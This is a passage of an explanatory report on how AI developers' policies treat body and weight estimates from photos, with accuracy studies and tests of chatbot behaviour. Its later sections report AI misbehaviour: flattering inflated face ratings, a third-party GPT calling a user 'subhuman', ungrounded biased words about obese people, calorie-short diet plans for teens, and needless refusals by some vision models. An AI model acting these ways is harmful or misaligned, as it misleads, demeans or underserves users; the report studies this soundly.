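The wording of the exemption has become narrower. In 2024, Anthropic exempted "wellness advice", which would naturally include telling a particular user to lift heavier weights. Anthropic now refers to content and education, and describes exempt health information as general, "without applying it to the individual's circumstances". A fitness app that recommends a training plan based on a user's photo is applying its advice to an individual, but it probably still needs no reviewer, because a training plan for a healthy adult is not a diagnosis or a treatment. An app that uses the same photo to tell the user they have obesity and recommend medication clearly does need a reviewer.

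Another exemption covers cases where the model applies a fixed formula and "exercises no judgment about the individual". Calculating a BMI of 25.0 fits this exemption if the user types in 72.3 kg and 1.70 m. If the user sends a photo instead, the exemption doesn't apply, because Claude has to judge both height and build before it can use the formula. This difference matters when the BMI feeds into a medical recommendation, but not when the user is merely curious.

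If an insurer wanted to set premiums from applicants' photos, Anthropic would require a qualified reviewer and disclosure to each applicant. Google would require human supervision for automated decisions that materially harm people's rights, and it names insurance as one of the areas this rule covers. Neither company specifically bans estimating an applicant's BMI from a photo, but both companies' privacy rules would still apply.

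Google has no wellness exemption in either document, and it hardly needs one because it has so few restrictions. Its user policy forbids misleading claims of health expertise only when someone makes them to deceive, so a developer who honestly describes a body-fat estimate as rough does not violate it.

### The answers side by side

The entries for Anthropic's system prompt refer to its passages on refusals, tone and wellbeing.

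| Question | Anthropic usage policy (from 12 November 2026) | Anthropic system prompt (1 September 2026) | Gemini guidelines (as of 30 August 2026) | Google prohibited-use policy (17 December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention body image or appearance? | Yes, bans "shaming, ranking, or critiquing" bodies by size or shape | Covers disordered eating and negative self-talk; ratings not stated | Not stated, apart from eating disorders | Not stated |
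| Does it limit inferring health or other traits from images? | Limits on biometric sorting and private health data; weight not stated | No mental health diagnoses, from any evidence | Not stated | Only where the law requires consent for biometrics |
| Does it separate the user's photo from someone else's? | For tracking and private data, by consent; not for body critiques | Not stated | Not stated | Bans insulting "others" and tracking without consent |
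| Does it set different rules for minors? | Extra duties for products that serve them | "Age-appropriate" replies if Claude suspects a minor | Not for questions about bodies | Not for questions about bodies |
| Does it permit fitness or wellness uses? | Yes, exempts wellness education from medical requirements | Not stated, but no precise guidance after signs of disordered eating | Not stated | Not stated |

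### Specific rules and general judgement

Anthropic has a specific rule on ranking bodies and a general principle of considering the user's wellbeing, which is supposed to guide Claude when no specific rule applies. Google has a short list of specific rules, and Gemini is supposed to handle other requests mostly according to what the user wants.

Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language and adding examples of unacceptable conduct to make the policy clearer, without introducing new policies or changing enforcement. It keeps the Gemini list short because it wants a tool that follows instructions and rarely fails to respond. Applying the list still requires some judgement, since Google says that context matters and that it considers educational, artistic and scientific purposes.

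A specific rule helps developers because they can apply it before building anything. Someone planning a leaderboard that ranks users by how lean they look can read Anthropic's policy and see that it's a bad idea. An instruction to care about wellbeing would leave them unsure, because some users would enjoy the competition and others would starve themselves to win.

But a specific rule can miss harmful cases and restrict harmless ones. Anthropic's rule doesn't cover a weight estimate that a vulnerable user will fixate on, and it covers a cruel score for a face only if the reply is also humiliating. Yet it applies to the bodybuilder and, read strictly, even to a woman who asks which of two dresses suits her shape, if the honest answer is that one makes her hips look wide.

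Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) favours good judgement over rigid rules because rules don't anticipate every situation and can work badly when a model follows them regardless of their purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* also predicts that explaining the company's intentions and reasons in training makes a model more likely to develop good values. This would help explain why a model might withhold a body-fat estimate from someone with an eating disorder, although the instruction mentions only diet and exercise guidance.

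Judgement is particularly useful when no single message looks wrong. A user might send a photo of their stomach every morning and ask only "any change?" Each answer could be accurate and polite, and a rule against scoring bodies wouldn't apply because the user never asks for a rating. Anthropic asks Claude to watch for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, which covers this case if the photos are in the same conversation.

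Specific instructions can also supply facts that judgement can't. Anthropic tells Claude to refer people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of NEDA's, which has been permanently disconnected. Without that instruction, a model with excellent values but outdated training data would send a distressed user to a number that no longer works.

The main objection to relying on judgement is that outsiders can't easily check it. Anyone can see whether a model gave a score out of ten, but people or another model have to grade the replies to determine whether it encouraged harsh self-criticism. Reasonable graders will disagree about a reply that gives someone a six in a kind way.

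High agreement between graders can be misleading as well. Suppose two graders each flag a share *v* of replies as harmful, but do so at random. They will agree on

$$v^2 + (1-v)^2$$

of the replies. If each flags 10%, they agree on 0.01 + 0.81, or 82%, without having any shared idea of what harm is. A company that reported 82% agreement on a wellbeing test would have shown very little unless it also reported how often the graders flagged anything.

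Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards. This promise is most useful on subjects the company tests. One system card includes a separate evaluation of disordered eating, next to the one on suicide and self-harm. Other headings in the same chapter cover child safety, political bias and elections, but none refers to rating bodies or inferring traits from photos. Some of the tests may still include such requests.

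Even a clear rule does not guarantee predictable behaviour. Google warns that language models are probabilistic and always produce new responses, so Gemini will sometimes break its guidelines. Axios quoted the same warning in 2024. Two people who send Gemini the same photo and question may get different answers. A rule against scoring bodies would at least let them tell which answer was the mistake.

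## Fitness tracking: where body estimates are allowed, and how accurate they are

OpenAI encourages people to ask ChatGPT about diet and exercise, and in 2026 it began letting them connect their fitness data. It has published no specific rule on whether ChatGPT may estimate an adult's weight or body fat from a photo. The case for allowing such estimates depends partly on their accuracy, which researchers have measured much better for purpose-built software than for chatbots.

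### What ChatGPT's health feature permits

In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI said that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. That January, it opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of users. The feature could draw on medical records, Apple Health and the food diary MyFitnessPal. OpenAI listed "get advice on how to approach your diet and workout routine" among its uses, which explicitly permits personal fitness advice.

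Users could also upload photos. OpenAI didn't specify what the photos might show, and its sample questions were about cholesterol and blood tests. But people who follow a training plan often take photos to record how their body changes, and a feature that advises on workouts is an obvious place to upload them. This implies that ChatGPT may discuss such photos, but not that it should give a numerical estimate or rating of the body in them.

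OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT to users across the United States in July, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, says the feature includes explanations of lab results, interactive charts, and summaries of changes in sleep, activity and workouts. OpenAI says the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Engadget's *OpenAI once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* points out that this disclaimer doesn't stop anyone from asking for more direct advice.

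| Request from an adult | Basis for allowing it |
|---|---|
| Advice on diet and workouts | Written, in the January announcement |
| A summary of changes in activity or sleep | Written, on the help page |
| Comments on a progress photo | Implied, because users can upload photos |
| Weight or body fat from a photo | Inferred, because no published rule forbids it |
| A diagnosis of obesity | None, since OpenAI excludes diagnosis |

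Connected data can make it pointless to estimate weight from a photo. If a user's smart scale saves readings to Apple Health and the user shares them, ChatGPT can look up a measured weight. A photo would then add information only about body shape.

ChatGPT can also bring up connected data unprompted, for example when it detects a new trend in someone's Apple Health records. The January version kept health information in a separate part of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT can now use it in any relevant conversation if the user allows it, such as a search for a restaurant that suits an allergy. If a user whose recorded weight has gone up asks for dinner ideas, a suggestion to eat something lighter could feel as intrusive as a remark about how they look on camera, even though they chose to share the data. Users who want to avoid this can set ChatGPT to ask before it uses their health data.

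The help page has no separate terms for people with eating disorders, so someone recovering from anorexia can connect a scale like any other user. OpenAI's general rules on self-harm and mental health still apply. The January version let users write instructions telling ChatGPT to avoid sensitive topics, which helps people who know that talk of weight is bad for them but not those who haven't yet recognised that they have a problem.

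The terms on age aren't fully consistent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora analiza la actividad física y salud en Android* (2026) reports that the Android version is only for users over 18. OpenAI advises adults who can't find the feature to check whether ChatGPT is treating them as teenagers, which also suggests that teenagers can't use it. But OpenAI lets parents turn the feature off on a teenager's linked account, which would be unnecessary if no teenager could use it. Linked teen accounts also get a safeguard against "extreme beauty ideals", according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. It is on by default, but parents may be able to turn it off.

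OpenAI intends the connected feature for the user's own records. It doesn't forbid looking into another person's health, but advises using a separate account or project for this, to try to keep ChatGPT from mixing up the two people's data.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) gives body photos no special status. They presumably count as information the user chose to give about their physical health. OpenAI promises not to sell such information, but a limited number of its staff and contractors might see it for safety work unless the user opts out.

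In early November 2026, OpenAI ruled out training its foundation models on conversations that used connected health data, whatever the user's settings. By the end of the month, it allowed such training if the user's general setting for improving its models was on, although it still excluded the synced data itself. A user who discusses a progress photo alongside their weight records now has to turn that setting off to keep the conversation out of training.

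### Anthropic, Google and outside apps

Anthropic announced a similar health function for Claude shortly after OpenAI's, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Health can understand users' medical data*. The usage policy's ban on ranking bodies and its written exemption for wellness education should also apply to that function. The policy does not mention estimating body fat from a photo, so permission to do so is only an inference.

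Google has gone furthest in research with PhotoScan, a system that estimates body fat from smartphone photos. *Google built a camera-based tool to estimate body fat* (Schenck, 2026) describes it as an easier way to get the kind of insight that usually requires an X-ray scan. TechRadar's *Sorry, Samsung — Google says its latest AI smartphone camera tool* notes that Google calls it "investigational" and has not released it to the public. Google evidently sees nothing improper in estimating body fat from a photo, but the volunteers in its study agreed to the photos, so the study doesn't give Gemini permission to judge any selfie it receives.

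Other companies can build a body-fat app on a general model through an API, or train their own model. With a general model, permission is again mostly inferred, because a developer may instruct the model to return numbers and no published rule specifically addresses body estimates. The limits on ChatGPT's health feature don't apply to the developer's app, so the developer mostly sets the terms on age, diagnosis and eating disorders.

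A company that trains its own model doesn't need to follow any chatbot developer's rules, and its users may get a worse product than the research suggests. The review *Mobile applications for the sport and exercise nutritionist* found that engineers had built software that estimated body fat reliably, but it wasn't available in app stores. Results for the apps people could download were mixed.

### BMI from a face

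Computer scientists were estimating BMI from social media pictures well before chatbots accepted images. For *Face-to-BMI* (2017), Kocabey, Camurcu and colleagues collected before-and-after pictures that Reddit users had posted with their height and both weights, and cropped out 4,206 faces. They ran each face through a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise people, then fitted a statistical model to predict BMI from the network's output.

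For people the model had not seen before, its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the BMIs calculated from the posts. The correlation was 0.71 for men and 0.57 for women. These figures sound respectable, but a correlation of *r* leaves a typical error, as a share of the natural spread in BMI, of at least

$$\sqrt{1-r^2} = \sqrt{1-0.65^2} \approx 0.76.$$

Predicting the average BMI for everyone, without using the picture, would have given a share of 1, so using the face removed only about a quarter of the error.

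The researchers showed crowd workers 900 pairs of faces and asked which person in each pair was more overweight. The workers' overall accuracy differed from the model's by less than two percentage points, and the workers were slightly better when the two BMIs were close. This task was easier than estimating a BMI, so the result doesn't show how far off a person's guess in kilograms would be.

The researchers called their tool "still noisy at the individual level" and thought it more suitable for comparing the average BMI of large groups. Only seven of the 4,206 faces belonged to underweight people, so a model trained on such data would have almost no evidence behind its estimate for someone with anorexia.

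### Digital Scale

*Digital Scale* (Manichand, Deuber and colleagues, 2025) used full-body photos and far more data. The photos came from WayBetter, a company whose weight-loss programme asks participants to photograph themselves from the front at several stages. To prevent cheating, participants also had to photograph their scale's display along with a randomly assigned word on paper, and human referees checked each submission. The heights are less reliable than the weights because participants reported them themselves at the start.

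More than 900,000 people had sent in photos over more than a decade. The researchers used 84,963 photos from the 25,353 people who had agreed to take part in research, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They filtered out about 16% of the photos automatically, mostly because the person took up too little of the frame. They also removed unusual poses and camera angles, including some selfies.
2. They trained a neural network on 70% of the photos, and used the rest to tune and test it. They kept all of one person's photos in the same group, so the network could not score well by remembering someone.
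3. They tested the network on a separate collection of social media photos that it had never seen.

The BMI estimates were wrong by 7.9% on average, or 2.56 BMI points, for new people from the WayBetter programme. The error rose to 9.1% when the researchers cropped the photos to the head and upper body, and to 11.1% when they left only the face. A mirror selfie from the chest up will therefore probably give a worse estimate than a full-length picture.

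The error on the outside photos was 13.4%, and further training on that collection reduced it to 8.6%. A smaller version of the network had an error of 11.7% on WayBetter photos and 23.1% on the outside ones. The outside results are more relevant to chatbots, because users send chatbots photos with varied lighting, clothing and backgrounds.

#### Where it fails

The researchers identified several likely sources of error. Participants stood at different distances from the camera, with nothing in the photo to show scale. The researchers suggest including an object of known size, such as a credit card. Each estimate used only one photo. Only 9% of the participants identified themselves as men and 42% did not report a gender, so the model may work less well for men.

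The researchers also warn that an error of 2.56 BMI points could put someone in the wrong medical category. A BMI of 27.5 is in the middle of the overweight range, which runs from 25 to 30. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true value, the estimate for someone with that BMI would fall outside the range about 44% of the time. If the errors are proportional to BMI, and so slightly smaller for this person than for the average participant, the figure is about 36%. A chatbot with this accuracy should not tell someone, based on a photo, that they are obese, even with a caveat.

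The study also reports an average weight error of 7.29 kg for full-body photos, which probably makes the photos look more informative than they are. Dividing 7.29 kg by 2.56 BMI points gives 2.85, the square of 1.69 m, a plausible average height. This suggests that the researchers converted BMI into weight using each participant's reported height. Without that height, the weight estimates would have been worse.

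### What the error means for someone who weighs 80 kg

If a person's height is known, a given percentage error in BMI is the same percentage error in weight. For someone who weighs 80 kg, the two main results for Digital Scale come to

$$80 \times 0.079 \approx 6.3\text{ kg} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 80 \times 0.134 \approx 10.7\text{ kg}.$$

These are average errors, so many estimates would be further off. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the right answer 90% of the time would run from about 67 to 93 kg at the lower error rate and from about 58 to 102 kg at the higher one. A photo gives grounds for such a range, but not for "about 80 kg" on its own, which most readers would take to mean within two or three kilograms.

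Suppose this person loses 2 kg in a month and takes a photo at the start and end. If the first estimate is 6.3 kg too low and the second is too high by a similar amount, the app will show a gain of about 10 kg, from about 74 to 84 kg. If the errors were reversed, someone whose weight had not changed would seem to have lost more than 12 kg.

Those are unlucky cases, and they ignore the fact that some errors repeat. If a model overestimates a man's weight because he has broad shoulders, it will probably do so in both photos, and that part of the error cancels out. Let *σ* be the typical size (standard deviation) of the error in one estimate, and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in the two photos. The typical error in the measured change is then

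$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

An average error of 6.3 kg corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.9 kg. If the errors in the two photos are unrelated, the typical error in the change is 11.2 kg, and the 2 kg loss would appear as a gain 43% of the time. Even if the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the typical error would be 3.5 kg and the loss would appear as a gain 29% of the time. Reducing the typical error to 1 kg would require a correlation above 0.99.

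Manichand and colleagues did not report this correlation, but they think photos from several dates could help track relative changes. In a related test, Kocabey and colleagues first trained their model on another photo of each person, taken at a different weight. The correlation between the model's estimates and true BMI rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. The test used faces and did not measure changes directly, but it suggests that one earlier photo helps only a little.

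A cheap bathroom scale would show the 2 kg loss, although food and water can shift its reading from day to day. For measuring weight, a photo is a poor substitute for a scale, which many people already own.

### Body fat is a better use for a photo

Few people can measure their body fat well at home, so a reasonably accurate estimate from a photo would give them new information. In a study of children and adults, *A method for measuring human body composition using digital images* found an average error of about 4.1 percentage points compared with DXA, the kind of X-ray scan that Try This used. *Smartphone camera based assessment of adiposity* (Majmudar, Chandra and colleagues, 2022) validated a method from Amazon in 134 people and found an average error of 2.16 points.

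Google's PhotoScan does about as well, with more evidence behind it. In *Beyond BMI*, Zhou, Charton and colleagues (2026) first trained the system on body outlines made from MRI scans of 35,323 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical research project. They then adapted it to front and side smartphone photos of 677 volunteers. The average error was 2.15 points in that group and 2.13 in a separate study of 132 people. Unlike Digital Scale, PhotoScan lost no accuracy on new participants, but those participants came to Google's own laboratory, where conditions were much more controlled than in a random selfie.

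| System | What it used | Tested on | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manichand and colleagues | One full-body photo | New people in the same programme | 7.9% of BMI |
| Manichand and colleagues | One full-body photo | Outside social media photos | 13.4% of BMI |
| Majmudar and colleagues | Smartphone photos | 134 people | 2.16 points of body fat |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two views, plus sex, height and weight | 132 people in a separate study | 2.13 points of body fat |

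The errors for BMI and body fat are in different units, so the smaller numbers in the lower half of the table don't by themselves show that those systems are better. PhotoScan also has a large advantage because it receives the person's height and weight. Its results therefore don't show that a photo can reveal weight, only that a photo can add useful detail when the person's weight is already known.

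PhotoScan is still poor at measuring a month's change in body fat. If someone who weighs 80 kg and has 30% body fat loses 2 kg of pure fat, their fat falls from 24 to 22 kg and their body fat percentage from 30 to 28.2. That 1.8-point drop is smaller than PhotoScan's average error. Part of the error may repeat from one photo to the next and cancel out when the estimates are compared, but PhotoScan also uses the person's weight in its calculation. The estimate could therefore fall because the scale reading fell, even if the user thought the photo had confirmed the fat loss.

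DXA has its own errors, so an app that matched it perfectly would still be a little wrong about a person's true body fat. Zhou and colleagues cite a standard error of 1.6 points against a more thorough method, although repeated DXA scans agree to within about one point when technicians follow strict rules for positioning people.

Some models are supported by much weaker evidence. *Multimodal AI for Body Fat Estimation* (2025) trained its image model on 282 Reddit photos whose posters had reported their own body-fat percentages. Only some posters said the figure came from a scan. If the rest had guessed from a mirror, the model learned in part to reproduce their guesses, and a low test error would mainly show that its estimates were close to those guesses.

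### How far the results apply to chatbots

These systems were each built for a single task, so their error rates don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Hello!'s set of height guesses and Try This's comparison with one scan are far too small to show whether ChatGPT is more or less accurate than these systems.

Three things could make a chatbot less accurate. Digital Scale's filters reject many unsuitable photos before the model makes an estimate, whereas a chatbot may well make one from a dim selfie in a winter coat. A chatbot can give different estimates for the same photo, which adds error when someone compares this month's number with last month's. The user's words might also affect the estimate, so someone who writes "I feel huge today" could plausibly get a higher number than someone who sends the same picture without comment.

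But a chatbot can also ask for the user's height or whether they lift weights, whereas Digital Scale has to produce a number from the image alone.

Researchers could usefully test a chatbot on the same outside photos that Manichand and colleagues used, first without the person's height and then with it. They would repeat each question several times, ask people to guess from the same photos, and include a baseline that gives everyone the average BMI. This would show how much the photo adds to what the model could work out without one. A test on celebrities would be less convincing, because the model's training data may include their heights and weights from online sources.

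### Reasons to allow estimates, and reasons to limit them

The best argument for allowing body estimates in fitness tracking is that monitoring helps people. The introduction to *A Smartphone Application for Personal Assessments of Body Composition and Phenotyping* cites research showing that people who track their weight and other body measurements are more successful at losing weight and keeping it off. That supports regular measurement, but not necessarily measurement from photos. If a photo estimate wrongly shows a gain of several kilograms after a month of effort, the user may well give up on a diet that was working.

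Body-fat estimates also have a medical use. Zhou and colleagues tested whether PhotoScan could help to identify people with insulin resistance, a condition linked to type 2 diabetes. Given one person with the condition and one without it, a model using only basic facts such as age, sex and BMI correctly identified who had it 69.2% of the time. Adding PhotoScan's measurements raised this to 76.0%, close to the 77.3% the model reached with a DXA scan. This is good evidence that photos contain health information that BMI doesn't capture, although it comes from a single study of 132 people. The model's result can give someone a reason to see a doctor, but it can't diagnose the condition.

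Manichand and colleagues give a stronger example for weight. In an emergency, a doctor may have to choose a drug dose for an unconscious patient who can't be weighed. An estimate 8% off could be much better than none. This is a good reason to develop the technology, but it hardly applies to a healthy adult at home with a phone.

Privacy is another reason to allow body estimates, as long as "private" means that no other person has to see the body. People may find it easier to photograph themselves at home than to undress for a stranger with a tape measure. But uploading the photo gives a company a revealing picture, because PhotoScan-style methods work best with minimal clothing. Digital Scale avoids this problem because it runs entirely on the user's phone. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers doesn't offer the same protection, even if it has a strong privacy notice.

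False precision is the best-supported reason for limits, because the error rates have been measured and their effect on a monthly comparison is simple to calculate. Developers can address much of this problem without making the chatbot refuse requests. It could give a range, use a measured weight if it has one, and decline to calculate a change from two photos when the error is larger than any likely change. It could still describe visible differences, such as a looser waistband, while noting that posture and lighting may explain them.

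Noisy estimates may also encourage repeated checking. If the estimate changes by several kilograms between photos, a worried user has a reason to take another, and sooner or later they will get the number they hoped for or feared. This is plausible, but none of the accuracy studies measured how often people came back or how they felt afterwards. A developer could test it fairly easily by comparing users who receive a number with users who receive only a description.

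The evidence on disordered eating is also indirect, since neither Hastings's account of young people seeking validation from ChatGPT nor Anthropic's instruction to withhold diet figures is a study of body estimates from photos. But a user with signs of disordered eating loses little if denied a weight estimate, because the estimate is poor and a clinician can weigh them properly. An athlete loses more without a body-fat estimate, so a developer who wants one rule for everyone has a better case for restricting weight estimates than body-fat estimates, even though a body-fat figure may be the more tempting target for someone who is ill.

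## How chatbots behave when tested against these rules

Purpose-built systems such as Digital Scale return a number for every suitable photo. A chatbot may answer, refuse, flatter the user or comment on something the user never raised, and developers' rules mostly cover which of these it should do. Testing a rule means sending a model photos and questions, then comparing its replies with the wording of the rule at the time. Researchers have run large tests of this kind with written prompts. Their tests with photos have mostly used faces or computer-generated people, and most reports of how chatbots respond to photos of real users' bodies are anecdotes.

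### SpecEval and OpenAI's own test

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested whether models follow the rules that their own developers publish. They took documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and worked in four steps:

1. They split each document into separate statements, such as OpenAI's guideline against unprompted personal comments.
2. GPT-4.1 invented situations that would test each statement and wrote prompts for them. Over three rounds, it used earlier results to look for more revealing prompts.
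3. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small random sample by hand.
4. They sent the prompts to 16 models from six developers, and language models judged whether each reply complied with the statement.

The study's main measure, called three-way consistency, has a developer's model answer the prompts and then judge its own answers against the developer's statements. This is a low bar, since a company's model should at least pass the company's rules when it does the marking. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. OpenAI's score means that about 700 of 920 replies passed.

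The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so these scores aren't compliance rates for ordinary conversations. They also used old documents, including Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For Google, they used the 2022 rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot, so the 0.64 is not evidence about the current guidelines for the Gemini app.

SpecEval doesn't test models on images. Its prompts about unsolicited personal comments are all text, so none of them tests whether a model will comment on a user's waist when it is visible in a photo sent during a chat about recipes. Ahmed and colleagues list image inputs as future work.

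OpenAI's own test also leaves out images. Guo and Wolfe used 596 text prompts and found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They wrote in March 2026 that OpenAI measures behaviour with images in separate internal tests. The evidence on photos therefore has to come from studies designed to measure something else, such as bias or taste in faces.

### Ratings and estimates that models give

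Under research conditions, commercial chatbots rate faces almost every time. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate 102 photographed faces from 1 to 7. The models refused 10 of 6,324 requests. All ten refusals came from Claude, which received 612 requests. Some models had refused in pilot runs, before the researchers settled on their final set-up, so the low figure doesn't show how often the ordinary apps would refuse.

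Most of these ratings didn't break the developers' rules, because neither OpenAI nor Google has published a specific rule against scoring an adult's looks, and Anthropic's ban covers body size and shape, not faces.

Chatbots also answer in reports about bodies, but these reports are anecdotes, like the body-fat estimate in Try This. Futurism relays interviews with several women in their early thirties who said they had good experiences when ChatGPT critiqued their looks and bodies. People who receive a refusal have less to report, so reports like these would mostly describe answers even if refusals were common.

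*Can ChatGPT rate body-related images like humans?* (2026) comes closer to a systematic test. Researchers had ChatGPT rate pictures of thin, muscular and more varied bodies to see whether it could replace human raters. But they asked how pleasant and how emotionally arousing the pictures were, which is not what users ask about their own photos.

The harshest reply on record came from a third-party chatbot built on ChatGPT. At the end of May 2025, the technology writer Molly White found "Looksmaxxing GPT" ranked sixth among the lifestyle chatbots on OpenAI's own page. It had analysed a photo of a man, classed him as "subhuman" and told him that invasive procedures were necessary. OpenAI later took the chatbot down, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI removes incredibly grim, previously recommended chatbot suggesting invasive surgeries to men*. This is a single example, but it fits what Vice described.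 The removal suggests that OpenAI found the chatbot unacceptable, but it doesn't show which rule OpenAI applied.

The rules that most clearly forbid an answer are those protecting teenagers, and the most relevant test of them involved diet advice. Science News' *AI may be giving teens bad nutrition advice* describes a study in which researchers asked five free chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1, for three-day meal plans for four imagined 15-year-olds, two in the overweight category and two in the obese category. On average, the chatbots' plans contained about 695 fewer calories a day than a dietitian's plans for the same teenagers.

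OpenAI's usage policy forbids promoting unhealthy dieting to minors, and a shortfall of that size could well qualify. A model trained to refuse crash diets could still produce these plans, because nobody asked for an extreme diet and the reply doesn't look dangerous unless someone adds up the calories. The researchers wrote their prompts in Turkish and sent no photos, so the result doesn't show how the chatbots would respond to a teenager's picture.

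### Flattery

A clinician interviewed in CU Anschutz's *Why are teens asking AI to rate their faces?* says people upload a picture and ask AI to "rate me really harshly". The face study suggests that they will have trouble getting a harsh score, because all four models gave higher ratings than the 2,513 people who had rated the same photos.

| Rater | Average rating (1 to 7) | Points above people | Reliability of a single run |
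|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 1.51 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 1.67 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 2.19 | 0.32 |

Grandas and colleagues conclude that the models overrate beauty. The models did rate faces higher than the human raters did, but it is less clear whose ratings were wrong. On the scale used, 1 meant much less attractive than average and 7 meant much more, so a typical group of faces should average about 4. GPT-5.3's ratings averaged 0.41 points above that midpoint, while the human ratings averaged 0.98 below it. Unless the volunteers in the photos were less attractive than most people, the human raters were also inaccurate, scoring the faces too low.

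The models were much better at ranking. Except for Grok's, their ratings correlated at about 0.75 with the average human rating of each face, compared with 0.59 for a typical individual rater. So an inflated score can still be informative if the user knows what the model usually gives. For example, a 5 from Grok sounds good but is slightly below its average.

The study's prompt didn't say whose face was in the photo, so the results can't show whether a chatbot flatters the user, which is what OpenAI's default against flattery addresses. Researchers could test this by sending each photo twice, once as "me" and once as "someone I saw online", and comparing the scores.

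The researchers work for QOVES, a company that sells personalised beauty advice and may gain if people distrust free chatbots. They disclosed this, registered their analysis plan before collecting data and published their scripts, but their paper has not been peer reviewed.

### Refusals where an answer is allowed

Models vary widely in how often they refuse to describe people. *VISTA* (2026) compares six models on pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49.1% to 64.7% of the time, depending on the group, and Qwen2-VL refused 35.4% to 50.8% of the time. Both refused most often when the person was Asian. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

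Some of those refusals were general statements about not judging people by appearance. Others were just statements that the model couldn't describe the person, and a few replies were blank. None of these helps a blind user who wants to know what a relative looks like, but a safety test that counted only harmful answers would pass all three.

Replies to requests for a weight estimate need a finer classification. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates refusals that cite a lack of visual evidence from other refusals. "A photo doesn't show your height, so I can't give a weight" would be the first kind, and "I don't comment on people's bodies" the second. The paper also separately marks replies that contain both refusal language and a real attempt at an answer, which would include "I can't know your weight, but I'd guess about 70 kg."

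A model's total refusal rate can overstate how often it refuses needlessly. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model receives 100 photos with a request for a weight. It answers 40, declines 35 because the height is missing, and refuses 25 in some other way. The total refusal rate is 60%, but only the last 25 look like needless refusals. The 35 replies about height are honest about uncertainty, and they come close to what OpenAI wants if they also ask for the height.

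### Larger bodies in a 2024 study

The largest study of how body type affects a model's answers is *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024). It used 171,000 computer-generated pictures of people in various occupations, grouped into sets. Within a set, the occupation and background stayed nearly the same while the person's race, gender or physical characteristics changed. For example, a set might show a thin man, an obese man, a thin woman and an obese woman as doctors in the same hospital. If a model describes them differently, their appearance is the likely reason.

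The researchers put the same questions to five open models and, on a smaller sample, to GPT-4o. In one prompt they asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics. In another they told the model to pretend to be the person and describe itself. None of the prompts mentioned weight. In total, the models produced more than 57 million responses.

#### Words about size and character

To find the words that set one group apart, the researchers used pointwise mutual information. For a word *w* and a group *g*, the standard formula is

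$$\text{PMI}(w,g)=\log\frac{p(w,g)}{p(w)\,p(g)}.$$

The value is positive when the word appears with the group more often than it would if the two were unrelated. GPT-4o then picked out the words that could reinforce a stereotype. In a manual check, 82% of its picks were right.

Some of the words the open models use for pictures of obese Latino people describe visible size, such as "heavyset" and "chubby". Others are guesses about health, such as "diabetes" and "sedentary", or judgements of character, such as "lazy", "unprofessional" and "incompetent".

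The words for size describe the picture, as the prompt asked. But nothing in a picture of someone at work shows that they are lazy or have diabetes, so those words are what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences. They are also the best measured example of models making unprompted remarks related to weight, a fault that OpenAI's testers saw once in an early version of GPT-4V.

A word that appears in only one reply in a thousand can still score high enough to make the list if it almost always appears with the same group. Howard and colleagues say that most of the time the models did not produce harmful content.

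#### Toxicity, job ratings and refusals

The researchers also scored each reply with Perspective, a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic on a scale from 0 to 1. For each set of pictures *c*, they took the gap between the most and least toxic replies:

$$\text{MaxToxicity}_c=\max_{g} t_{c,g}-\min_{g} t_{c,g},$$

where *t* is the toxicity score for the picture of group *g*. In sets that varied gender and physical characteristics, the five-keyword question gave average gaps of 0.14 to 0.23 for the open models and 0.08 for GPT-4o. When the gap was in the top tenth, the most toxic reply was about an obese person 60–80% of the time. Other pictures in these sets showed people who were thin, young, old or tattooed, so obese people made up only a minority.

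When the researchers asked for numerical ratings, such as a performance review from 1 to 10, most groups scored about the same, but obese people tended to get lower ratings for job performance, competence and warmth. A picture can't justify a performance rating, so the difference is a bias.

GPT-4o refused the five-keyword question for 4–6% of pictures of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups in those sets. This difference is hard to defend under any rule, because whether the question is acceptable shouldn't depend on the weight of the person pictured. Howard and colleagues suggest that a filter may have blocked toxic replies before they reached the user, in which case GPT-4o's low toxicity score is partly due to the filter.

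The findings on body size come only from computer-generated pictures. Howard and colleagues repeated part of the toxicity test with real photos, but those had labels only for gender, ethnicity and age. An image generator may draw obese people as sweaty or untidy, which may explain some of the words.

### Whether newer models do better

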